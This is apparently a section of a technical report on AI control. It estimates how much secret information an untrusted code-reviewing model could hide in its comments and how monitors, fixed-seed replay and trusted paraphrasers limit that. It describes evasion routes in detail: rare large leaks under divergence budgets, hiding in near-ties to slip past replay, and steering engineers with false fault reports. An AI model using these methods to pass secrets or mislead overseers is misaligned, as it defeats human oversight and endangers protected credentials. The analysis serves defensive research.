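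Base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, are much less predictable. Jiang (2026), in *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography*, had three of them continue web pages in English, Chinese and Japanese. A standard hiding method carried 3.79 to 4.05 bits per token, or 98.5 to 99.2% of the available entropy, so the entropy was about 3.8 to 4.1 bits per token. That is roughly six times the figure for Llama 3 in Pang and Bai's tests, although one of Jiang's models, Llama-3.1-8B, belongs to the same family.

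For the code reviewer's comment of 200 tokens, these rates give very different ceilings:

| Source of the rate | Bits per token | Bits in the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Any token in the vocabulary | 17.6 | 3,520 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Chinese web text (Jiang) | 4.08 | 816 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English web text (Jiang) | 3.85 | 770 |
| Qwen2, answering instructions (Pang and Bai) | 1.56 | 312 |
| Mistral, answering instructions (Pang and Bai) | 0.822 | 164 |
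| Llama 3, answering instructions (Pang and Bai) | 0.617 | 123 |
| A more predictable reviewer | 0.5 | 100 |

Even at 0.5 bits per token, the comment can hold a 64-bit key and accounts for 90% of the bits in the review. All the models in the table are small by current standards, and a frontier model's comments on code might be more or less predictable. Rates for models of similar size differ by a factor of six, so a defender should measure the reviewer's own comments before relying on any of these rates.

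Published hiding schemes now get so close to the entropy that a defender shouldn't assume any shortfall. Pang and Bai proved that their scheme carries, for long messages, at least

$$H - \frac{\sqrt{\lambda/2^N}}{\ln 2} \text{ bits per token}$$

where H is the average entropy per token, N is a parameter of the scheme, and $e^{-\lambda}$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With N = 20, as in their tests, and λ = 20, the shortfall is only 0.006 bits. Earlier guarantees were weak for predictable text. One was $\tfrac12 H - \tfrac12$, which is negative at Llama 3's entropy and so promises nothing.

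One step in Pang and Bai's proof treats every token's probability as 1, which understates the shortfall for unlikely tokens, so the measurements are better evidence. The scheme used 98.4 to 99.2% of the available information on the three models, compared with 40 to 93% for seven earlier schemes. A detector trained to separate the scheme's texts from ordinary ones scored 50 to 51% on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, about what guessing would give.

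A sender can lose a little capacity by sending plain text instead of tokens, because the receiver may split the text differently, for example by reading "weekend" as one token where the sender wrote "week" and "end". Jiang proved a limit for schemes that follow the model's distribution exactly, never make an error with any model, and consult the model only along the text as the sender wrote it. In his measurements, these schemes lose 7 to 9% of the entropy. A defender can't subtract that loss from the ceiling, because other methods avoid most or all of it. One method recovered most of it by consulting the model four to five times per token. The standard method avoids the loss by accepting occasional errors, and it lost 162 of 1,800 texts.

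A sender may be able to exceed the entropy ceiling when the reader is human. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) reports a method in which the visible text is no longer than the hidden one and still reads as meaningful. A hidden text of 200 tokens with the entropy of Jiang's English continuations would put about 770 bits in one comment. The paper deliberately avoids a formal model of innocent text, which it compares to "building a palace on the sand", and considers only how plausible the result looks, which is much the same test an engineer applies when skimming a review comment.

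### A monitor with a reference distribution

In the running example, trusted software samples the tokens, so it has the reviewer's probabilities as well as the finished comment. At each step, it can compare those probabilities with a reference distribution Q, such as the predictions of a weaker trusted model that was given everything except the secret. The difference between the two distributions limits how much the comment can reveal about the secret.

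Let $P_x$ be the distribution of comments the reviewer writes when the secret is x, and let P be its average over all secrets. Mutual information measures how far the comments for each secret differ from the average comment, and replacing that average by Q can only increase the result:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_x p(x)\,D(P_x \,\|\, P) = \sum_x p(x)\,D(P_x \,\|\, Q) - D(P \,\|\, Q) \le \sum_x p(x)\,D(P_x \,\|\, Q)$$

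The divergence of a whole comment is the sum of the divergences of its tokens, each averaged over the text that might come before it:

$$D(P_x \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(P_x(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, Q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

So the hidden information is at most the sum, over the tokens, of the average divergence of the reviewer's token distribution from Q. This average is over the reviewer's texts, while Cachin's divergence averages over innocent ones. The bound holds for each possible key separately, so it still holds if the reviewer shares a secret code with an accomplice.

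Suppose Q gives "fix" and "repair" a probability of 1/2 each, and the reviewer wants to send one secret bit. It raises the probability of "fix" to 75% if the bit is 1 and lowers it to 25% if the bit is 0. Either way the divergence is

$$0.75 \log_2 \frac{0.75}{0.5} + 0.25 \log_2 \frac{0.25}{0.5} \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

If the secret bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, an accomplice who sees the word learns 0.19 bits on average, which is exactly the bound.

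A defender could allow 0.05 bits per token. The reviewer could then shift a 50-50 choice to about 63-37, and a 200-token comment could hide at most 10 bits on average. The software can enforce this limit by blending the reviewer's probabilities with Q whenever the two differ too much.

This works only if accomplices can't find out the random numbers that the software uses for sampling, because those numbers would make it easier to tell how the reviewer changed the odds. Q must also come from a model that hasn't read the secret. If the reference model has read the password, it may predict the password in a comment, and the reviewer could then copy it while using little of the budget. The budget also restricts honest information. The stronger model is used as the reviewer because it can find flaws that the weaker model misses, but reporting such a flaw uses up the budget because it requires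 text to which the weaker model assigns a low probability.

### Averages and rare large leaks

The divergence bound limits mutual information, which is an average, so it can allow large leaks in a fraction of comments. A reviewer could draw 84% of its comments from Q and use each of the other 16% to send a complete 64-bit key, in a comment to which Q assigns probability $2^{-64}$. The average divergence is about 9.6 bits, which is within a 10-bit budget for the comment. But the accomplice's chance of guessing the key rises from $2^{-64}$ to 16%, a min-entropy leakage of 61.4 bits.

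Limiting the divergence at each token separately makes such large leaks harder but still possible, because that divergence is also an average. With a budget of 0.05 bits per token, the reviewer can give a probability of 0.5% to a token that has a probability of 1 in 200,000 under Q, making it 1,000 times as likely.

Capping the ratio itself closes this gap. Suppose the software never lets any token become more than $2^c$ times as likely as it is under Q. Multiplying over n tokens, no comment is more than $2^{cn}$ times as likely, whatever the secret, so

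$$\log_2 \sum_y \max_x P_x(y) \;\le\; \log_2 \sum_y 2^{cn}\, Q(y) = cn$$

The left side is the min-entropy capacity, so the cap gives the same guarantee as a count of outputs that comes to $cn$ bits.

The guarantee leaves the reviewer little freedom in choosing words. To keep 200 tokens within 10 bits, c must be 0.05, so no token may be more than 3.5% likelier than under Q. A 50–50 choice can shift only to about 52–48, compared with 63–37 under the divergence budget. A less restrictive version caps the ratio for the whole comment at 1,024. The capacity is still 10 bits, but the reviewer can use most of it on the few words that identify a flaw.

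### The square-root law

A sender who doesn't know the distribution of innocent text can't imitate it perfectly, and the small errors add up. The result is the square-root law, which *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) states for the simplest case. In that case, the innocent text consists of n independent yes-or-no choices, each "yes" with probability p. A hidden message uses about m of these choices, which come out "yes" with a slightly different probability q.

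The monitor only has to count the yeses. With 10,000 choices and p = 0.5, the count averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. If the message uses 200 choices with q = 0.75, the count rises by 50, which is easy to mistake for chance. If it uses 2,000 choices, the count rises by 500, or ten standard deviations, and the monitor can be practically certain that there is a message. With 40,000 choices, the standard deviation is 100, so the message can use 400 choices at the same risk as 200 out of 10,000. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the same rule of thumb, that four times as much cover allows only twice as many hidden bits.

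Ker proved that the law limits every monitor, including those that use cleverer tests than counting. The message shifts the average probability of "yes" by an amount proportional to m/n, and the divergence at each choice grows with the square of that shift. Over n choices the total is proportional to

$$n \times \left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{m^2}{n}$$

If m grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, this total shrinks towards zero, and by Cachin's inequality every monitor becomes unreliable. If m grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$, a monitor can eventually detect the message by counting. Ker reports similar results for sources in which each symbol depends on earlier ones and for messages spread over many separate texts that a monitor examines together.

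The square-root law does not hold in every setting. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), a sender who changes about $\sqrt{n}$ symbols of an n-symbol cover can hide about $\sqrt{n}\log n$ bits, and a sender who can write the cover themselves can hide an amount proportional to n. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking the square-root results "with a pinch of salt" because researchers disagree about which hiding methods are realistic.

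Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who knows the distribution of innocent content. Ker's *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010) points out that perfect hiding assumes a sender who knows this distribution exactly, while the square-root law assumes that the monitor knows it and the sender doesn't. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that neither side knows it for photographs and other digital media, so perfect hiding in them will probably never be possible.

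### Which limit applies to a model's own text

A language model is better placed to hide messages than someone who hides them in photographs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Secure Generative Linguistic Steganography*, separate two ways generated text can give a sender away. The model's distribution may differ from natural human writing, and the hiding method may distort the model's distribution. Recent schemes have almost eliminated the distortion, but *A Plug-and-Play Method for Improving Imperceptibility and Capacity* (2024) finds that the difference from human writing is still large enough to matter for senders who want their text to pass as human.

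Everyone knows that an AI model wrote the review, so a comment that reads like AI text arouses no suspicion. The innocent distribution is whatever the reviewer would write if it were hiding nothing. The reviewer may know this distribution, but its overseer has no agreed sample of it. The reviewer's past comments can't supply one, because they may contain hidden messages too. If the reviewer has been hiding messages from the start, a monitor trained on those comments would learn to treat text with hidden messages as normal. The square-root law gives no protection here, so the defender should assume that the number of hidden bits grows in proportion to the length of the text.

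Using a trusted model's distribution Q as the reference does not restore the square-root law, even though the monitor then knows Q exactly and the reviewer may not. An honest, more capable reviewer also differs from Q at nearly every token, so the monitor has to allow some divergence per token to let its comments through. A dishonest reviewer can use that allowance. At 0.05 bits per token, the bound is 10 bits for 200 tokens and 40 bits for 800, so four times the text again allows four times the hidden information.

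Some defences don't need a sample of innocent text. Fixed-seed replay checks how the server sampled the tokens, paraphrasing replaces the reviewer's wording, and the steganographic gap compares readers who know a hidden code with equally able readers who don't.

### A bound for single texts

Entropy and divergence describe distributions, while a defender often has only one comment to judge. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, uses a measure that applies to individual texts. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Shportko considers a model that rewrites an existing text $M_1$ as $M_2$, keeping its meaning but adding a hidden message P, and argues that

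$$K(M_2) \ge K(M_1) + K(P) - O(\log n)$$

where n is the combined length of the two texts. If this is right, the rewritten text must be more complex than the original by about as much as the hidden message contains.

The proof relies on conflicting assumptions. Shportko's definition of "same meaning" requires a description S from which a short program can produce either text. A short program can also extract the hidden message from $M_2$, so a short program could compute the message from S alone. The proof then treats S as recoverable from the text, which would make the message recoverable from the original $M_1$ as well. But a later step requires the message to be independent of $M_1$. These assumptions are consistent only for messages so simple that the bound is almost uninformative about them.

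If a fixed program can extract P from $M_2$, a weaker inequality still holds, with K(P) at most K($M_2$) plus a constant. This resembles the entropy ceiling but applies to a single text. It is hard to use because no program can compute K in general, and for a comment of 200 tokens the unknown constant could be larger than the hidden message. The original inequality also doesn't cover a reviewer that writes a new comment, because there is no earlier text to compare the comment with.

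Shportko also tested whether a computable score could stand in for complexity. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote 300 passages to hide 3 bits per sentence, and a decoder recovered 95.7% of the sentences' codes. The score, which measures how surprising a text is to one language model relative to another, averaged 1.65 for these texts and 1.34 after a second model paraphrased them. The difference is statistically significant, but paraphrasing lowered the score of only 63% of the texts, so the score would be a poor test of any one comment. The comparison also leaves out the original passages, so it doesn't show that hiding the messages raised the score.

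## Lowering the count by rerunning the model or rewriting its text

An organisation can reduce how much information a comment carries without giving up comments. It can rerun the model to check that the server sent the text the model produced, which helps if an attacker has taken over the server. It can also have a trusted model rewrite the text so that nobody reads the original wording, which helps against the untrusted model itself.

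### How fixed-seed replay works

Rinberg and colleagues designed replay for a tampered server that leaks a model's weights, and it relies on the seed to make sampling repeatable. According to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, most modern serving software uses the Gumbel-max method. The seed determines a random number $g_i$ for every token, the software adds it to the token's score $z_i$, and the token with the highest total wins:

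$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + T g_i)$$

Here T is the temperature. Over many seeds, each token wins as often as its probability says it should.

A rerun may still pick a different winner, because the scores differ slightly between runs. Computers round the result of every addition, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c), and the order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on how many requests it is handling. The rounding error matters only when two scores are nearly tied. If "fix" scores 2.31 and "repair" scores 2.30, an error of 0.02 can reverse them, but it can't reverse scores of 2.9 and 1.7.

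Near-ties between tokens are uncommon, but one is enough to change the rest of a reply. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always taking its top-scoring token, and produced 80 different texts. Rinberg and colleagues sent GPT-4o mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times and arranged the replies as a tree. About 95% of the points in the tree had a single continuation, and nearly all the others had two. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine, 99.8% of the points had a single continuation, so busy shared servers cause much of the variation.

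To check a reply, a trusted server takes the logged prompt, reply and seed, and works out which token the model should have produced at each position. It reads the whole text in one pass, which is typically three to five times as efficient as generating the reply again. It predicts each token from the text that was actually sent, so one mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

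The shared seed makes this check much stricter than a statistical test of whether the text looks like the model's work. Even a perfect hiding scheme would fail a replay, because only one text matches the seed and encoding a hidden message usually requires a different one.

### From a score to a number of bits

The verifier has to tolerate honest mismatches, so it scores each token by how easily numerical noise could have produced it. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, use this form of the score:

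$$\text{score} = \ln \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Δ is the gap between the winning total and the total of the token the server sent, σ is the assumed size of the noise, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A matching token has a gap of zero and scores ln ½, or about −0.69. Larger gaps give lower scores.

The verifier accepts every token that scores above a threshold. If $A_t$ is the set of accepted tokens at position t, an attacker who wants to avoid an alarm has $|A_t|$ options there, so the whole reply can carry at most

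$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t| \text{ bits}$$

Most positions have one accepted token and contribute nothing.

The result depends heavily on the settings. With σ = 1 and a threshold of −5, the verifier accepts any token whose total is within about 3.5 of the winner's. At a position where the model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, the verifier would accept both 78% of the time, and each position where it accepted both would carry a full bit. With a smaller σ, the verifier accepts fewer tokens but raises more false alarms.

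Rinberg and colleagues improved the trade-off by also checking each token's rank in the model's raw scores. They call a low-scoring token "suspicious" if it ranks near the top, for example in the first eight, and "dangerous" if it ranks lower. With a cutoff of eight, they count a suspicious token as $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits, and a dangerous one as the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size.

The experiments used four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations, with replies of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B, the best settings limited the attacker to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum amount of information and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.01% of honest tokens as dangerous. Stealing the weights would take over 200 times as long, so a theft that would otherwise take two days would take more than a year.

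For the code reviewer's comment, 0.5% of the 3,520-bit ceiling is 17.6 bits, or 0.088 bits per token. But this 200-fold reduction is relative to an attacker who can send any token, including gibberish. An attacker whose text already had to look normal was limited to the text's entropy, which Pang and Bai measured at 0.62 to 1.56 bits per token for models answering instructions. Replay reduces those rates by a factor of 7 to 18.

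The 0.5% is also an average over honest replies, so it isn't a strict upper limit. Like the free bits for a single output of a constrained format, it reflects only the options along the path the model took, and an attacker could look for prompts with more near-ties. The figure also holds only if an attacker sends no more suspicious tokens than an honest server does. An attacker who could send only suspicious tokens would have about 3 bits per token, or 600 bits in a comment.

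Capping the number of suspicious tokens helps, but the attacker can still choose where to put them. If 0.5% of tokens may be suspicious, the choice among eight tokens at those positions carries 0.015 bits per token, averaged over all tokens. The choice of positions carries up to another 0.045 bits per token, three times as much.

### What the theorems establish

Rinberg and colleagues also prove three limits, under different assumptions about the attacker. Theorem 5.1 applies even if the sender and the accomplice both know the seed. The verifier rejects a reply of $\ell$ tokens if its probability under honest replay is below $2^{-r\ell}$, where $r$ is a threshold in bits per token. At most $2^{r\ell}$ replies can have at least that probability, because the probabilities of all replies sum to 1. An accepted reply therefore carries at most $r\ell$ bits, and this part of the theorem is sound.

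The theorem's limit on false alarms is much less useful. For a vocabulary of size V, it is

$$\alpha \le V^{\ell}\, 2^{-r\ell} = 2^{\ell(\log_2 V - r)}$$

This bound exceeds 1 whenever r is below $\log_2 V$, so it doesn't limit the false alarm rate there. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, r would have to be above 17.6 for the bound to be useful, but the verifier would then accept as many bits as the vocabulary can carry. The theorem therefore never guarantees both few false alarms and a small leak. A defender has to measure the false alarms on honest traffic, as Rinberg and colleagues do in their experiments.

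The other two theorems assume that the accomplice doesn't know the seed. Both describe the noise by assuming that a fraction p of positions have q acceptable tokens and the rest have only one. Rinberg and colleagues suggest p = 0.02 and q = 2, based on their experiments.

Theorem 5.2 adds a strict condition, that the server must commit to each token before it receives the random numbers for the next. The paper presents the result as very strong, but the printed formula gives

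$$\log_2 q - h(1-p) - (1-p)\log_2(q-1) \approx 0.86 \text{ bits per token}$$

where $h(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability x. Theorem 5.3, which the paper calls slightly weaker, gives just over 0.02.

The 0.86 is wrong because it counts every symbol the sender doesn't control as an error. Those symbols are unrelated to the message, so with two symbols they are right half the time by chance. The error rate is therefore 49%, not 98%, and the capacity is 1 − h(0.49), or about 0.0003 bits per token. The formula would correctly give 0.86 at a 98% error rate, because the receiver could reverse every symbol and be right 98% of the time. The 0.0003 figure assumes a simplified case where forced tokens look to the accomplice like coin flips between two symbols. A safer limit under the same conditions is $p \log_2 q$, or 0.02 bits per token, since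 the sender has a choice at only 2% of positions.

Theorem 5.3 covers a sender who does a limited search for replies with more near-ties than usual. Its limit is $(p+\delta)\log_2 q$, where δ is a safety margin, and the chance that this limit fails shrinks as the text gets longer. The guarantee is good against somebody stealing billions of weights but useless for one short comment. With 200 tokens, a margin of 0.02 and 200 attempts, the proof's limit on the chance of failure is about 41, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. With 5,000 tokens and 5,000 attempts, it is far below one in a billion.

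A simpler count covers short replies too. Each position multiplies the expected number of acceptable replies by 1 − p + pq, so for ℓ tokens the expected number is

$$(1 + p(q-1))^{\ell} = 1.02^{\ell}$$

which is $\log_2 1.02$, or 0.029 bits per token. For 200 tokens, that is about 52 replies, or 5.7 bits. Because it counts every acceptable reply, it holds however long the sender searches and even if the accomplice knows the seed. Like both of the later theorems, it assumes that near-ties occur independently with probability p, and an attacker who picks unusual prompts may be able to break that assumption.

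| Limit on a tampered server | Bits per token | Bits in a 200-token comment |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 17.6 | 3,520 |
| Theorem 5.2 as printed | 0.86 | 172 |
| Measured average for Qwen3-30B | under 0.088 | under 17.6 |
| Count of acceptable replies, p = 0.02, q = 2 | 0.029 | 5.7 |
| Theorem 5.3 without its margin or chance of failure | 0.02 | 4 |

### Slow leaks behind honest noise

Even a very low rate of false alarms becomes a problem when the verifier checks every token. At a rate of 0.01% per token, about 2% of honest 200-token comments would set off an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues let each organisation decide how to combine evidence from many tokens.

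Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. On four open models, 0.40 to 1.75% of honest tokens failed to match on replay, and 41 to 87% of honest replies contained at least one mismatch. Over 250 replies, the rule raised an alarm in at least 98% of honest streams. It also missed every stream from an attacker who didn't know the seed, because that attacker used only high-ranking tokens, which counted as suspicious rather than dangerous.

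Their own monitor combines evidence over whole replies. It looks for mismatches at positions where the winner was well ahead, since noise rarely explains those. The evidence starts at 1, and after each reply the monitor multiplies it by

$$1 + \lambda(A - q)$$

where A is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is now an upper estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and λ is a weight based on earlier replies. If q is 10% and λ is 5, a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and a clean reply halves it. For honest replies the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5, which is exactly 1. Evidence that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, no matter how long the monitor runs. Adding the chance that the estimate of q was too low, they get an overall limit of 1% on false alarms, provided that the prompts and the serving software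 stay the same.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caught every stream from an attacker who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 replies, and had no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed can restrict the hidden message to near-ties, where honest mismatches also occur. The team caught every such stream on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, but none at 0.030 bits per token on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has more honest mismatches.

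At that undetected rate, copying the 30-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter would take about 16 trillion tokens. Leaking a 64-bit key would take only 11 of the code reviewer's comments. Replay therefore protects weights much better than it protects passwords.

Removing the noise would help with both. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation to calculations that depend on how many requests a server handles together. The lab's replacement software gave identical results on 1,000 runs but reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and the developers of the serving system SGLang later cut the loss to about 34%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports fully repeatable calculations with minimal overhead. *Vosti* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that a request gives the same result however the server batches or caches it.

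If every honest token matches, the verifier can reject any mismatch, so the server can only send the right text or fail the check. The option to fail adds one possible outcome to the count. But repeatability usually requires the same software and hardware on both servers, and Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary where those differ.

### What replay cannot catch

None of these limits applies to an untrusted model that encodes the message in its own probabilities, because a faithful rerun reproduces the message. Replay therefore doesn't lower the 3,520-bit ceiling on what the code reviewer itself can pass through its comment.

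Replay is still useful against such a model. Limits on how far the reviewer's probabilities may depart from a reference distribution work only if the server applies them and samples correctly. A second machine can detect a server that didn't apply the limits by rerunning the generation with them in place.

The attacker must not be able to influence the seeds. A server that can choose among 1,024 seeds can choose among the texts they produce, which lets it pass up to 10 bits per reply that a replay won't detect. Unlimited retries have the same effect. The logs must also be complete, because the verifier can't check a reply it never receives.

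Checks that compare a model's activations instead of its sampled tokens don't remove the need for the seed. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest server could write any text, run the model over it, and send activations that match. The match would prove only that the model had processed the text.

For large volumes of replies, Rinberg and colleagues recommend checking a random sample. If 1% of replies carry hidden data, about 460 checks give a 99% chance of finding at least one such reply. But a key can fit in a single reply, and a 1% sample would miss that reply 99 times in 100. An organisation that wants to protect its passwords should replay every review before anyone sees it, and send the standard "escalate" review instead if the check fails. Since checking is three to five times as efficient as generating, replaying every review adds roughly 20 to 33% to the cost of running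 the model.

### Rewriting as a noisy channel

A trusted rewriter addresses the problem that replay leaves open by changing the untrusted model's words. By the data-processing inequality, a rewriter that sees only the comment can't increase the leak. It removes less of the leak the more closely its wording follows the original.

Take one place in the comment where "fix" and "repair" would do equally well, and let the reviewer use it for a secret bit. If the rewriter switches the word with probability e, the place becomes a line that flips a fraction e of its digits, with a capacity of 1 − h(e). Over 20 such places:

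| Chance that the rewriter switches a word | Shannon capacity | Min-entropy capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| 10% | 10.6 bits | 17.0 bits |
| 40% | 0.58 bits | 5.3 bits |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

A light edit leaves much of the message intact, and even a heavy one protects less than the Shannon figure suggests. At a switching rate of 40%, the comment still makes a correct guess at a 20-bit secret up to 38 times as likely. The leak disappears only at 50%, where the rewriter chooses its word independently of the original.

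A rewriter that always writes "repair" for both words also removes the bit, without using randomness. A fixed rule that swaps each word for the other removes nothing, because an accomplice who knows the rule can undo it. Text that looks thoroughly reworded may therefore still carry everything the original did.

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, found that after paraphrasing, even the best hiding schemes they built carried no more than 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At about four characters per token, that would be 2 or 3 bits for the reviewer's comment. But testing particular schemes gives only a lower bound on what a channel can carry, and stronger models may find better schemes. Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, later found that hidden codes can emerge when training rewards them and can survive paraphrasing.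 For a current model, 3 bits per kilobyte is therefore not a safe ceiling.

### The game between hider and rewriter

Information theorists had worked out the best that either side could do long before language models. O'Sullivan, Moulin and Ettinger (1998), in *Information theoretic analysis of steganography*, treated hiding as a game. The hider changes an original text S into X, the attacker changes X into Y, and the payoff is the information that gets through to a receiver who knows the original:

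$$I(X;Y \mid S)$$

Both players may make only limited changes, because somebody will notice if the hider changes too much, and the text loses its value if the attacker does. The attacker in this theory corresponds to the trusted rewriter, which is on the defender's side.

The code reviewer's choices can illustrate the solution. Let the text contain 100 independent choices between two equally likely words. The hider may change a share $D_1$ of them and the rewriter a share $D_2$, neither above one half. With best play on both sides, the hidden information per choice is

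$$C = h\big(D_1(1-D_2) + D_2(1-D_1)\big) - h(D_2)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about what the receiver will see, and the second is the part that comes from the rewriter's noise.

| Choices the rewriter may change | Hidden bits if the hider may change 10% | Hidden bits if the hider chooses freely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 100 |
| 10% | 21.1 | 53.1 |
| 30% | 4.4 | 11.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

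The last column applies to an untrusted model that writes its own comment, since it has no original to stay close to. The top entry in that column is the entropy of the text. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) proves in general that, in Moulin's version of the problem, the capacity equals the entropy of innocent text when there is no rewriting and no limit on the hider's changes.

O'Sullivan and Moulin (2003), in *Information-theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding*, extended the theory to receivers who don't know the original. The capacity becomes

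$$C = \max_{Q}\, \min_{A}\, \big[\, I(U;Y \mid K) - I(U;S \mid K)\, \big]$$

Q is the hider's method, A is the attacker's method, K is any secret key or other knowledge the hider and receiver share, and U is the codeword that represents the message. The first term is what the receiver can learn about the codeword from the altered text. The second is the reduction in capacity from choosing a codeword that suits the original, which the hider has to do because the receiver can't subtract the original out. In some cases this reduction is zero, and the capacity is the same whether or not the receiver knows the original.

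In WashU's *Theory can help disable terrorists' messages* (2003), O'Sullivan said that the limit matters to both sides, because the hider can't hide more and the attacker can't block more. The formula assumes that the rewriter knows the hider's method and responds in the best possible way. A real paraphraser doesn't know the reviewer's code, so it may let through more than the capacity, C. C therefore measures how good rewriting could be, and the defender has to analyse a particular paraphraser to find a ceiling on what it lets through.

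The original formula also describes long texts and an attacker who treats each symbol separately. *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels* (2026) starts from a theorem about a single use of the channel and recovers the original formula as a special case. Single-use results suit a short comment better because averages over long texts can hide what happens in one message.

The 1998 paper also found that optimal hiding corresponds to channel coding, which protects a message against noise, and that the optimal attack corresponds to data compression. This suggests that a rewriter should keep as little of the comment as its purpose allows, rather than only swapping synonyms, which does much less to remove a hidden message.

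### Why meaning survives

A rewriter that is any use has to preserve what the comment means, so it can't remove information that the meaning carries. Write m(Y) for the meaning of the original comment Y, and let Z be a faithful rewrite, so that m(Z) = m(Y). Then for any secret X and any gain function,

$$V_g(X \mid m(Y)) \;\le\; V_g(X \mid Z) \;\le\; V_g(X \mid Y)$$

The right-hand inequality is the data processing inequality. The left-hand one holds because anyone who has the rewrite can work out its meaning. So even a perfect paraphraser can't reduce the leak below the information in the meaning, which can be as much as $\log_2 M$ bits if the reviewer can express $M$ different meanings.

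M can be large even if everything the reviewer writes is true. Suppose the change contains 20 minor faults and the comment mentions three. There are 1,140 ways to choose the three, so the choice carries 10.2 bits, and their order carries another 2.6. A rewriter can remove the 2.6 bits by sorting the list, but it can't remove the 10.2 without changing which faults the engineer hears about.

Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, apply this distinction to information hiding by grouping symbols into classes with the same meaning. In a vocabulary of eight words that form four pairs of synonyms, each word can carry 3 bits if the wording survives, but only 2 if a rewriter shuffles the words within each pair. Huo and Xiang prove that if their model allows no extra tolerance for changes in meaning, hiding in meaning carries at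 most as much information as hiding in individual symbols. If it allows some, either method can carry more. Their model is far simpler than real comments, where meanings overlap and depend on context, but paraphrasing reduces capacity in the same way, by merging synonyms.

Steering depends on meaning even more than leaking does. If the reviewer falsely writes that file 12 contains the flaw and file 31 is fine, a faithful paraphrase will mislead the engineer as much as the original would. A rewriter that summarises may make the false claim easier to find.

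### What the watermark impossibility result implies

The strongest theoretical support for rewriting comes from research on watermarks, hidden statistical marks that let a developer recognise text from its own model. A watermark is strong if nobody with realistic computing power can erase it without making the text noticeably worse. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that strong watermarks are impossible under natural assumptions.

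Their attacker needs two tools, one that makes a small random change to a text and one that judges whether the result is still a good answer to the prompt. The attacker changes the text repeatedly, undoing any change that lowers the quality, and doesn't need to know how the watermark works. If small changes can eventually lead from any good answer to almost any other, the text ends up as a nearly random good answer that depends little on the original. A usable watermark must be rare among texts that its owner didn't mark, or it would cause constant false alarms, so the final text almost certainly doesn't have it.

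With an untrusted model, the defender does the erasing, so the result helps the defender. The same random walk would destroy even a message that no efficient monitor could detect, because the defender can apply the walk to every comment without first deciding which ones are suspicious.

How completely the hidden message is erased depends on how many changes the defender makes. Let δ be the most by which the message can still alter the probability of any event involving the final text. An accomplice's chance of guessing the message then rises by at most δ. If δ is 1%, a 64-bit key that was practically impossible to guess might have a 1% chance of being guessed, a min-entropy leakage of about 57 bits. Protecting such a key requires a δ close to $2^{-64}$, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a practical number of changes will make δ that small.

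The larger difficulty is how to judge quality. Watermark removers can accept any good answer to the prompt, but the engineer wants this reviewer's answer, because the reviewer may have found a flaw that the trusted model missed. If the trusted model could recognise a correct review without help, the organisation would have much less need of the untrusted one. In practice, the judge has to check whether the new comment means the same as the old one, which limits the walk to paraphrases. The walk therefore erases the original wording but keeps all the bits carried by the choice of meaning.

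A defender can still put an upper bound on that remainder by splitting the rewriter in two. One trusted component reads the comment and fills in a short form, such as the type of flaw from a list of 30 and the line number up to 2,000. A second component, which never sees the original, writes a new comment from the form. There are at most 60,000 ways to fill in the form, whatever the untrusted model writes, so the new comment carries at most 15.9 bits about anything the model knew. The engineer loses any detail that doesn't fit the form. Training a paraphraser to narrow the steganographic gap is less drastic, but it gives measured results rather than an upper bound.

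## Adding up the bits over repeated and interactive use

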